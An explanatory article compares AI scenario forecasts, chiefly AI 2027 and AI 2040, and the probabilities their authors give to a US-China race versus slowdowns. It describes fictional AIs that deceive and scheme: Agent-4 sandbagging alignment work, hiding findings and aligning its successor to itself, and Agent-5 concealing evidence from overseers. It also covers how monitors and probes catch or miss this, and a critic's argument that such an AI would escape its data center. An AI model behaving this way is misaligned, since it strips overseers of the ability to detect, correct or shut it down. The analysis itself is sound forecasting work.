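# Race dynamics in scenario forecasts of advanced AI: which paths are judged most likely

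## What scenario forecasts are and what they mean by a race

A scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story about one possible future, which its authors try to make as accurate as they can. Several well-known ones cover advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They go year by year or month by month, with figures for things such as computing power and company revenue, and some split into branches at a decision whose outcome is uncertain. In more than one forecast, the branch that the authors consider most likely is a race, in which companies and states develop AI at close to full speed because each fears that a rival will reach advanced AI first.

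The race is toward superintelligence, which *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now directs the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. On an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, he added "faster and cheaper" to the definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for a single system that can do a wide range of tasks, much as one person can. Kokotajlo calls the term deliberately vague and won't argue about whether current models already qualify.

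### How the stories get from here to superintelligence

The step that matters most is automated AI research: AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results that human researchers used to handle. If each generation of systems does this better than the one before, the next generation arrives sooner, and it in turn speeds up the one after that. An intelligence explosion is the burst of rapid progress that results. (Recursive self-improvement is another name for the loop.)

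*AI 2027* measures this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027 (when AI takes over coding), 10 in June and about 50 in September. Superintelligence follows in December. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that pace roughly their median guess for 2027, and think a pace up to five times slower or faster is plausible.

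The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which by their estimate supply about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5 times faster. The multiplier also describes only how fast research goes, not how much progress is left to make. If ordinary research would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, research at 100 times the pace would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

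Misalignment means that an AI has goals its developers did not intend. In *AI 2027*, this risk comes from training. Developers reward good performance, but outside a fairly narrow range of checkable tasks they can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest, so they reward both. In the story, a model called Agent-3 is misaligned but does not work against its developers. Its successor, Agent-4, understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them.

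The lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Kokotajlo put the lead of US companies over China at "something like six months" in August 2026. *AI 2027* has the front-runner begin three to nine months ahead of other companies, and by August 2027 its Chinese rival is two months behind. A lead can get shorter in calendar time and still represent more research. The front-runner's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so those two months equal somewhere between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic research at the old human pace.

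### From a blog post to three kinds of document

The genre in its present form goes back to *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a post published on August 6, 2021. Kokotajlo tried to write the most realistic future history he could. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas in reality the ending follows from the events. He meant to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", and he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

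It diverged less than he expected. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the post with him. He had foreseen a US-Chinese fight over chips (though he put it in 2024, and it began in 2022), a shift from making models bigger to making them run longer before they answer, and the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026. He had also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into ideological territories, which he now thinks he basically got wrong, and he expected new chip factories to start operating much sooner than they did. This is a good record for a five-year story written before ChatGPT, but it mostly covers technology and products, while claims about a race require predicting how governments behave under pressure.

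The race became central to scenario forecasts in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), which is a series of essays rather than a dated story but contains most of the plot. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" based on trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each of which was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He argued that automated researchers could compress ten years of such algorithmic gains, or five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000), into a year or less. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, in competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said this would be an all-out race if we are lucky and a war if we are not.

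*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. It shares much of that outline but can't have come entirely from it, because Eli Lifland had written a first draft early in 2024. The team used the 2021 method at larger scale. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo describes the finished scenario as a best guess, at each point, about what would most likely happen next.

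Lifland qualified that phrase in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He pointed out that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step produces a future that is too normal. If a wild event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, the writer leaves it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. So the team aimed for what they thought most likely on the big points, such as government involvement and misalignment, and filled in details that they knew to be individually improbable. Lifland suspects that they still included too few crazy events.

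Other groups write sets of contrasting scenarios for planning. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, from a "Slow Burn" in which progress stalls to a "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the original 2023 exercise, the office took five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A diverse set lets officials test whether a policy would work in very different futures. The office does not assess how likely each scenario is. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, takes a similar approach. It varies how fast AI improves and whether one developer or many control it, and presents five scenarios with two endings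 each. A race is included in such a set as a test case, so its presence doesn't show that anyone thought it probable.

A prescriptive scenario assumes that somebody adopts a recommended policy and then predicts what follows. The leading example is *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, open their AI research to each other and to the public, and scale up slowly under mutual inspection. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's announcement.

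*Plan A* does not predict that governments will adopt its plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario simply assumes America acts wisely, while every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when that would benefit them. The purpose is to stress-test the policy. Kokotajlo thinks that many ambitious plans for AI turn out not to work once somebody writes down, step by step, how they would go.

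### Who is racing whom

*AI 2027* describes two races, which it calls "twin arms races". The first is between American companies. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leader, releases a stronger model in early 2026 because competitors have matched its last one, and it focuses on automating AI research to pull ahead of them. The second is between the United States and China, where the best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by a company called DeepCent. The governments compete through export controls on chips, theft of a model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), retaliatory cyberattacks, and the repositioning of military forces around Taiwan.

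The race at home and the race abroad interact, but one does not always intensify the other. In July 2027 the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, because they are losing, and the President declines. A month later the White House draws up a contingency plan to seize the trailing companies' data centers and hand them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, against 10 percent for DeepCent. This plan would end the domestic race in order to win the international one. A forecast that "the race continues" can therefore mean anything from half a dozen rival firms to a single national project each in the United States and China.

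Firms in most industries hurry, but a developer in these scenarios is racing only when it would accept a slower and safer pace if it could be sure that its rivals would too. At the crucial moment in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, and the objection is that its rival DeepCent is just two months behind.

### Three claims in one

"The race is the most likely path" usually combines three claims: that developers will keep racing, that the race will soon reach superintelligence, and that it will end badly. Larsen and colleagues hold views close to all three. They do not expect whoever is ahead to slow down unilaterally, they think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and they do not expect humans to keep effective control if the race continues.

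But developers could keep racing without AI advancing dramatically. The Government Office for Science expects global competition over AI to continue, yet only one of its five scenarios has AI overtaking experts in almost every area by 2030. In the "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, companies spend heavily on ever larger training runs and run short of good data. One firm makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used, and in one of the two endings it gets only modest gains. By then talk of an arms race has mostly died down, because defense analysts have concluded that the technology won't give either side a decisive edge.

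Aschenbrenner expects a race and superintelligence by the end of the decade, but he thinks people can solve the problem of controlling such systems, and he wants the United States and its allies to win. He also says that failure could easily be catastrophic. Kokotajlo considers loss of control the most likely result of racing, though he acknowledges that others put its probability at only 10 percent. A race could also end badly without loss of control. Larsen and colleagues argue that even obedient superintelligences would give a tiny group, or one person, power over everybody else, so someone who isn't very worried about misalignment may still fear the outcome.

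These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. A company's refusal to slow down is evidence that racing will continue, but it provides almost no evidence about how near superintelligence is or whether anyone could control it.

### Mode, median and conditional probability

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens if another does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that developers keep racing, a 60 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030 if they do, and a 60 percent chance that things end badly if both of those happen. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29 percent, even though each step is more likely than not. This is why Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims.

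The mode of a forecast is its most probable value, and the median is the value with half the probability on each side. Suppose a forecaster gives 25 percent to superintelligence arriving in 2027, 15 percent each to 2028 and 2029, 10 percent to 2030, and spreads the remaining 35 percent over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, because that is the year the running total passes 50 percent. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 75 percent chance that superintelligence arrives later.

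*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for AGI at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 when the scenario was published. It moved as late as 2030 toward the end of 2025 and was back to about 2028 by August 2026.

For named paths such as "race" or "treaty", unlike dates, people use "most likely" to mean the mode, the path with the highest probability. If there are two paths, as in the race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027*, the more likely one must have at least half of their combined probability. If there are five, the most likely one can have much less. *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives the authors' range for a full-speed race, their most likely path, as 25 to 50 percent.

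## Why the authors of AI 2027 judged the race ending more likely

*AI 2027* follows one storyline up to October 2027, then splits into two when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. The authors think the committee is more likely to keep using it. Most of their reasons concern the situation they expect such a committee to face, so their argument depends on the events leading up to the vote.

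### How the story reaches the vote

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's effort to automate AI research makes its models' weights worth stealing, because anyone who copies them can speed up their own research too. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. China's intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights but expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterward. They must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

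In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which already triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of the model's weights from each of about 25 servers, which takes less than two hours in total. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little immediate damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks.

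The theft gives China a better model but no more chips. By August DeepCent has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and is two months behind. China has also lost its last spy, and new export controls make the gap more likely to grow than shrink. China would like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested because Washington prefers to extend its lead.

Meanwhile, OpenBrain has lost much of its ability to see what its models are thinking. Current models reason by writing text, and each token (a word or part of a word) carries about 17 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of a vocabulary of 100,000. In March 2027 OpenBrain switches to "neuralese", which feeds thousands of internal numbers straight back into the model. Neuralese can carry over 1,000 times more information than text, but people can't read it. AI 2027 concedes that a lot depends on this step. It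 expects misalignment to be much easier to notice, and the story to be more optimistic, if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English.

The warning signs appear in September. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when the monitors add random noise to it, as though the noise had disrupted a deliberate effort to do them badly. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

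The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or got a last-minute treaty, both of which look extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the company proceed at almost full speed.

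### Two endings from one vote

In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so only two members need to switch sides to change the result.

If the committee carries on, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the fixes haven't worked and Agent-4 has only become more careful. Its main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. By then DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader is frightened by what America could do to his government and by his own researchers' evidence that the AIs are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask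 the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

In the race ending of AI 2027, humans probably have their last chance to keep control in December 2027, though hardly anyone notices. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing, and both countries let AI direct a huge industrial buildup. The two sides make peace in 2029, when the AIs propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its design is a compromise only between the two AIs. In mid-2030, when people get in the way of its expansion, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

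In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise in alignment (the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend). The researchers isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each one the same questions. Because the versions can't coordinate, they start telling contradictory lies. It turns out that Agent-4 has mostly solved how to interpret a neural network's internals and has been hiding the solution so that it can align its successor to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

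The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English and makes algorithmic research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is also misaligned, but the researchers can read its reasoning, and they use it to test training methods until they find one that works. Their first aligned model, Safer-2, arrives in January 2028 and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Replacing Agent-4 has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, and DeepCent has caught up.

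OpenBrain stays ahead by gaining computing power. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over private industry, to carry out a version of the White House's August plan. Five trailing American companies close their AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and their leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. By February 2028, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

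Then the race resumes. Safer-3 tells the President he can hold back, race hard or make a deal, and he chooses to race hard. In April some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligence in this ending, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is so close. China has also pressed on with an AI it suspects is misaligned, because it sees no way to slow down without falling further behind. In July 2028 the two AIs negotiate a treaty and a joint successor, much as they do in the race ending, but here the American AI is aligned and reports the whole conversation to the White House, while the Chinese AI betrays its own government. By 2030 the Chinese Communist Party has fallen in a bloodless coup, and the United States effectively controls a world government.

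The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is also mostly a race. OpenBrain slows for a few months, early enough to catch Agent-4, but it competes with China before, during and after the slowdown. AI 2027 judges the race ending more likely because it doubts that the leader would slow down even for that long, and that things would go well if it did.

### Why they expect the committee to carry on

The two-month gap is much of the reason. Scott Alexander gives his own version of the argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He compares superintelligence to a monopoly on nuclear weapons, in that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and a rival about to come second has a strong incentive to do something desperate. He thinks the pressure continues once superintelligence exists. If one country automates its economy wholeheartedly and grows 50 percent a year while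 the other grows 25 percent, he writes, a delay of more than about a year is national suicide in slow motion. He acknowledges that the same fears could produce a deal, and leaves readers to decide how likely that is.

The evidence of danger falls short of proof. The safety team's experiments on models it deliberately made misaligned suggest that OpenBrain's methods could neither remove scheming nor reliably detect it. Good test results therefore can't rule out that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the experiments don't show that it is. The probes do suggest misalignment, but they often raise false alarms. Skeptics can also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm inside a secure data center with Agent-3 watching it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets convincing evidence only after the committee has voted to slow down, so a committee that insists on proof first will never get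 it.

The committee members who vote also stand to gain from continuing. The company's leaders would keep their lead, and the officials believe the country will lose catastrophically to China if it stops. The public is much more hostile to AI, but Alexander, again on Astral Codex Ten, expects events to move too fast for a grassroots campaign or a safety law to matter. He thinks the outcome would depend on a company's executives, its alignment team and how loudly its ordinary employees complain. An appendix to *AI 2027* reports that, judging by personal conversations, most people at the leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown at all. This evidence is informal and dates from 2025 or earlier, but it concerns the kind of people who would sit on such a committee.

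Finally, the AI gives the committee little reason to worry. Agent-4 mostly does the work it is given. It has no need to escape, because OpenBrain will trust it with more and more, including the design of its successor, as long as it looks aligned. After the vote, Agent-5 knows what kind of evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. A committee that wrongly carries on therefore soon loses any way of learning that it was wrong, whereas it could discover and reverse an unnecessary slowdown.

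This explains well why a committee might make the wrong choice, but it depends on several things going wrong at once. The same ten people might well vote the other way if they had a longer lead, could read the model's reasoning, or faced a model that was worse at hiding its scheming.

### How the second ending came about

*AI 2027* started with the race ending, based on what seemed most plausible to its authors. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, rather than what would most likely happen if the committee voted to slow down. A slowdown could still fail because the researchers don't find a training method that works, or find one that only seems to. *AI 2027* has no ending of that kind. The slowdown ending is therefore less likely than a vote to slow down, but a reader who sees only two endings can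 easily take the two probabilities to be the same.

Eli Lifland explained on AXRP in August 2026 why AI 2027 has two endings. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and they thought two plausible outcomes would appeal to more readers.

The AI 2027 team tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They couldn't make it realistic, because a much longer slowdown required geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to believe. In the published ending, OpenBrain therefore solves alignment in the little time it has. Lifland agreed with his interviewer that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should.

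He said all the authors would agree that the people in the slowdown ending could not be very confident that things would go well, and that the intelligence explosion was still uncomfortably fast. Beyond that, their probabilities would differ. Alexander also disagrees with his colleagues about a later step, the conversion of existing factories to make robots. During the Second World War, Ford took three years to get a bomber factory at Willow Run producing a plane an hour, and the scenario has superintelligence manage a comparable conversion in about one year. Alexander is skeptical, though he says he has only vague heuristics to set against the others' research. His doubt concerns how quickly AI could do without people in 2028, and has little bearing on how the committee would vote in 2027.

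AI 2027 treats slowing down as the better choice at the fork. But it describes the rest of the slowdown ending as muddling through, with help from luck and from decent people who win power struggles, and it doesn't recommend this as a plan. It also acknowledges that the ending's technical assumptions about alignment are optimistic.

### A critic who finds the good ending even less likely

Max Harms goes further in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of losing control of AI. Harms, who is writing for himself and not for the institute, calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other ending.

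One of Harms's reasons is that a real system at Agent-4's level would have read *AI 2027* during training and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape its data center as a precaution and to set up countermeasures that trigger if anyone turns it off. If he is right, the October vote may come too late to matter. *AI 2027* keeps Agent-4 in place on the grounds that waiting serves it better than a risky escape, but this holds only if Agent-4 is confident of winning the vote, which it loses in the scenario's slowdown ending.

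He also doubts that the American or Chinese leader would take misalignment seriously, because people used to managing others will assume that the AI needs better oversight, when it needs a fundamentally different design. He thinks coordination would work less well than it does in the slowdown ending. If one country stops and goes back to an older model, the other will overtake it. If both stop, enthusiasts will take the models to a third country and start again. He thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

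Harms disagrees with much of what AI 2027 predicts before its two endings diverge, but he still expects a race that ends in loss of control. He doubts that China would use up valuable spies to steal Agent-2, since it is comfortable following closely behind. He expects several American companies to stay almost level, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. He also thinks the scenario's secrecy is unlikely, because he expects companies to keep releasing their best models to attract staff and investors. AI 2027's conclusion evidently doesn't depend on the theft or on a single front-runner. It may depend heavily on the view, which Harms shares, that alignment is hard and that companies will probably get it wrong.

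The authors later explored one of his points in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The scenario starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind as 2027 begins. By the authors' reasoning, this should make a voluntary pause even harder, because the leader would have to worry about companies at home as well as DeepCent.

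### A critic who doubts the race itself

A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine expects fast progress and thinks that AI research will eventually be automatable, but calls the scenario a "backwards rationalisation" of how a singularity, or runaway AI progress, could happen. One of the authors had presented it as a conservative forecast in which existing trends continue. The reviewer finds it aggressive, and thinks that an AI able to match the best human coders could come at any time from 2027 to 2035.

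Taken literally, the charge of reasoning backward fits the slowdown ending better. AI 2027 says that its main story was written forward, without aiming at any particular ending, whereas the slowdown was written specifically to leave humans in control. But the reviewer's main objection is to a series of generous assumptions that all favor the same result, and writing forward doesn't prevent that.

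The most important of these assumptions is how much automated coders would speed up research. AI 2027's supporting forecast estimates that they would make research five times faster, while the reviewer's estimate ranges from 20 percent faster to three times faster. The reviewer estimates that in March 2027 OpenBrain uses about 1.2 million top-end chips to run 200,000 AI coders and another 5 million for experiments, which leaves each coder only 25 chips to experiment with. AI research is empirical, and results from small models often don't carry over to larger ones, so a company may have to test an idea at 10 or 12 different scales before using it in a big training run. The reviewer would therefore rather have 33,000 coders and 6 million chips for experiments.

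Alexander responds to this kind of argument on Astral Codex Ten, though not to the review itself. He accepts that experiments need computing power and that this limits progress, but says that better researchers get more out of the same chips. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would go with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander thinks these small gains compound until they produce superintelligence in about a year. But how quickly the gains compound depends on their initial size, and "somewhat faster" is much less than five times faster. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence that AI helpers would speed up research than that they would do so as fast as forecast.

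If AI sped up research less, the committee would have less reason to fear a pause when it votes. A two-month lead is worth 50 months of human-paced research at OpenBrain's August multiplier of 25, but would be worth only six months at a multiplier of 3. Slower progress would also give legislators and the public more time to act. Because of this slower pace, the reviewer doubts that a small lead before AI research is automated would become an enormous one afterward. The reviewer is also unsure that better AI would let one country dominate the rest. Unless both happened, the competition need not become a matter of national survival.

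The reviewer also finds the leaders' behavior "extremely unrealistic". Great powers want to keep deterrence stable, so a real committee would be alarmed by a chance to overturn it, but the one in the scenario is "jubilant". The passages quoted against the scenario come from both endings. In the race ending, the President refuses to stop while winning, and in the slowdown ending, the President decides to race hard. Harms, by contrast, thinks the scenario makes the world too sane.

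Alexander and the reviewer both draw on the early nuclear age. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening it with war. The United States did neither. Alexander thinks von Neumann's logic was sound, and that superintelligence might make it more tempting by allowing bloodless regime change. The reviewer takes the episode as a warning against such logic. The US decision is some evidence that leaders with a large advantage may decline to use it, but the scenario's committee faces a less drastic choice than war, because its members only have to let OpenBrain keep working to bring about the race ending.

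## The odds the AI 2040 authors gave to five paths

*AI 2040* splits into five paths after an American presidential election, whereas *AI 2027*, by an overlapping group of authors, splits into two after a committee vote. Five of the six *AI 2040* authors have put probabilities on the main paths, and all five rank a full-speed race as the most likely. Only one of them thinks it as likely as not, and Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his figure within a month of publication.

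### The choice in 2029

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 election, partly because the data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget. The authors leave open who wins, but the winner takes office in 2029 and carries out the AI policy he or she argued for.

AI 2040 lays out the five paths in a flowchart. As Kokotajlo explained on Lawfare, the first question is whether the United States should race China through the intelligence explosion. A president who likes that idea, or sees no alternative, then decides whether to slow down at all for safety. Not slowing down is Plan D. To slow down, the country can use up a few months of its lead (Plan C), or also slow China down against its will (Plan B). A president who thinks the race is crazy needs a deal with China, either for a shutdown (Plan S) or for the slow, verified scale-up that AI 2040 recommends (Plan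 A).

Eli Lifland wrote a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, that defines the options more exactly and splits Plan C in two. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarizes the definitions:

- Plan D (race): The leading AI projects go through the intelligence explosion at nearly full speed, while spending a small share of their resources, but at least 1 percent, on safety. If they spend less than 1 percent, they are on a still worse path, Plan E.
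- Plan C (burn the lead): The leading company gives up at least a month of its lead to work on safety. It does this without any domestic regulation.
- Plan C+ (domestic regulation): The government slows American developers by at least two months through regulation. It may also use measures such as export controls, but it does not sabotage China's program.
- Plan B (sabotage China): The United States sabotages Chinese AI development to widen its lead, and spends the extra time on safety. One variant uses only cyberattacks and interference with supply chains, and the other adds physical attacks.
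- Plan A (verified slowdown): The United States and China slow down under mutual inspection and make almost all AI research public.
- Plan S (shutdown): Governments halt progress at the frontier for at least a few years. People can go on using existing models.

*AI 2040* includes a short story for each alternative to Plan A. In the Plan D story, the president promises light-touch regulation, AI takes over coding in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives about a year later. In the Plan C story, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. The leading lab reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China. *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of Plan C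 and to the race ending for the rest of Plan D.

Under Plan B, the government merges the major American labs into one project that the president ultimately controls, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to the AIs and escalating toward war. Under Plan S, China accepts a global moratorium, covert projects appear everywhere, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

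These paths are less separate than they look in the chart. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that Plans B, C and D could each be a fallback if negotiations failed. They are fallbacks in the short stories, where talks collapse because Washington won't let China verify American compliance. A president could therefore campaign on a deal and end up on Plan C, so the odds can't just be a forecast of what the next president will want.

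The boundaries between the paths are also unclear. Kokotajlo counts regulation and guardrails as part of Plan C, and on Lawfare he called very strict export controls a moderate version of Plan B. In the supplement, however, both kinds of measure can belong to C+. He also pointed out that the chart leaves out unilateral restraint, in which the United States does the right thing and hopes that China follows.

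Tóth Csaba, commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040*, thought the scenarios had missed a government takeover of the AI companies, which he believes would obviously win votes if the public disliked the companies enough. The Plan B story includes something similar, but only as part of a campaign against China. A takeover for domestic reasons would be hard to place on the chart.

### How likely they think each path is

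Lifland, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Ryan Greenblatt gave estimates. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting competition. Hamamoto reports these figures from the supplement:

| Path | Probability that it happens |
|---|---|
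| Plan D, race | 25–50% (Larsen 50, Kokotajlo 30, Dean 30, Greenblatt 28, Lifland 25) |
| Plan C+, domestic regulation | 8–25% |
| Plan C, burn the lead | 10–20% |
| Plan B, sabotage China | 8–15% |
| Plan A, verified slowdown | 3–15% |
| Plan S, shutdown | Part of "Other" |

Lifland gave Plan D 25 percent, which is also the highest figure anybody gave C+. If that C+ figure is also his, he considers domestic regulation and a full-speed race equally likely, and more likely than any other path.

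None of the five thinks Plan D is more likely than not. Larsen gives it exactly 50 percent, and the other four give it between 25 and 30 percent. Much of the remaining probability still goes to paths that involve competition. Kokotajlo describes Plan C as fundamentally a slightly slower race with China, and Plan B is a race with sabotage added. The lowest figures anyone gave B, C and C+ add up to 26 percent, so even Lifland, who gives Plan D 25 percent, must give at least 51 percent to the four paths on which the two countries have no deal.

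The table also gives a rough estimate for the fork in *AI 2027*, whose race and slowdown endings correspond to Plan D and the plain version of Plan C, respectively. If those were the only two possibilities, the probability of the race would be between 56 percent (25/(25 + 20)) and 83 percent (50/(50 + 10)). The remaining probability covers only the decision to slow down, not the happy ending that follows it in *AI 2027*.

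### The reasons they give

Larsen and his co-authors don't expect the front-runner to have much of a lead or to give it up voluntarily. *AI 2040* also suggests that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand that they might end up with enormous power over everyone else but go ahead anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. If so, better evidence of danger might not change their minds, because each could believe the danger would be greater with somebody else in charge.

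Plan D is also what happens if nobody acts, and Kokotajlo says the D can stand for "do nothing" or "default". Plans A and S need two hostile governments to agree, Plan B needs a president willing to risk a war, and Plan C+ needs a government willing to regulate its most valuable industry. Plan C needs only one company to hold back, but it must do so while its rivals catch up. This is a good reason to expect Plan D when politics is quiet, but a weaker one in the world AI 2040 describes, where AI dominates an election and a candidate who promises to do nothing might well lose.

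The team has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they have run about 100, most starting a few months before AI research is automated. Usually the United States and China race, the American companies race one another, and the president struggles with the companies for power. The public gets very angry but doesn't accomplish much. The games end after about a year of game time, with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. In one game, AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they might not be able to align their successors, and recommended a pause, but the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster.

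I would be wrong to treat these games as 100 independent forecasts, though.

Most of the games begin in the world of *AI 2027*, where the race is already close, and the team ran some of them as research for that scenario. The players' later behavior is more informative because the starting position doesn't determine it. After an incident such as an AI escaping from a data center, national leaders often reverse course and cooperate to shut everything down, usually too late. Three or four games ended with most of the world's data centers off and an international consortium planning a slow restart, while a covert project raced ahead on smuggled chips and a rogue AI hid on laptops. Those games start as Plan D and end as something like Plan A, and it isn't obvious which of the two they should count toward.

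The short stories give only one reason for Plan A's low odds, the dispute over inspections. Greenblatt says only that it "isn't likely to happen". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, an outside commentary on the blog thezvi, relays a more specific argument that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would never sign a deal that kept America ahead, while America would insist on staying ahead. If so, no terms would be acceptable to both countries. The post responds that agreements often look impossible until circumstances force them, much as lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments did before Covid. Kokotajlo similarly thinks people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. This is as much a reason to be unsure about Plan D as about Plan A.

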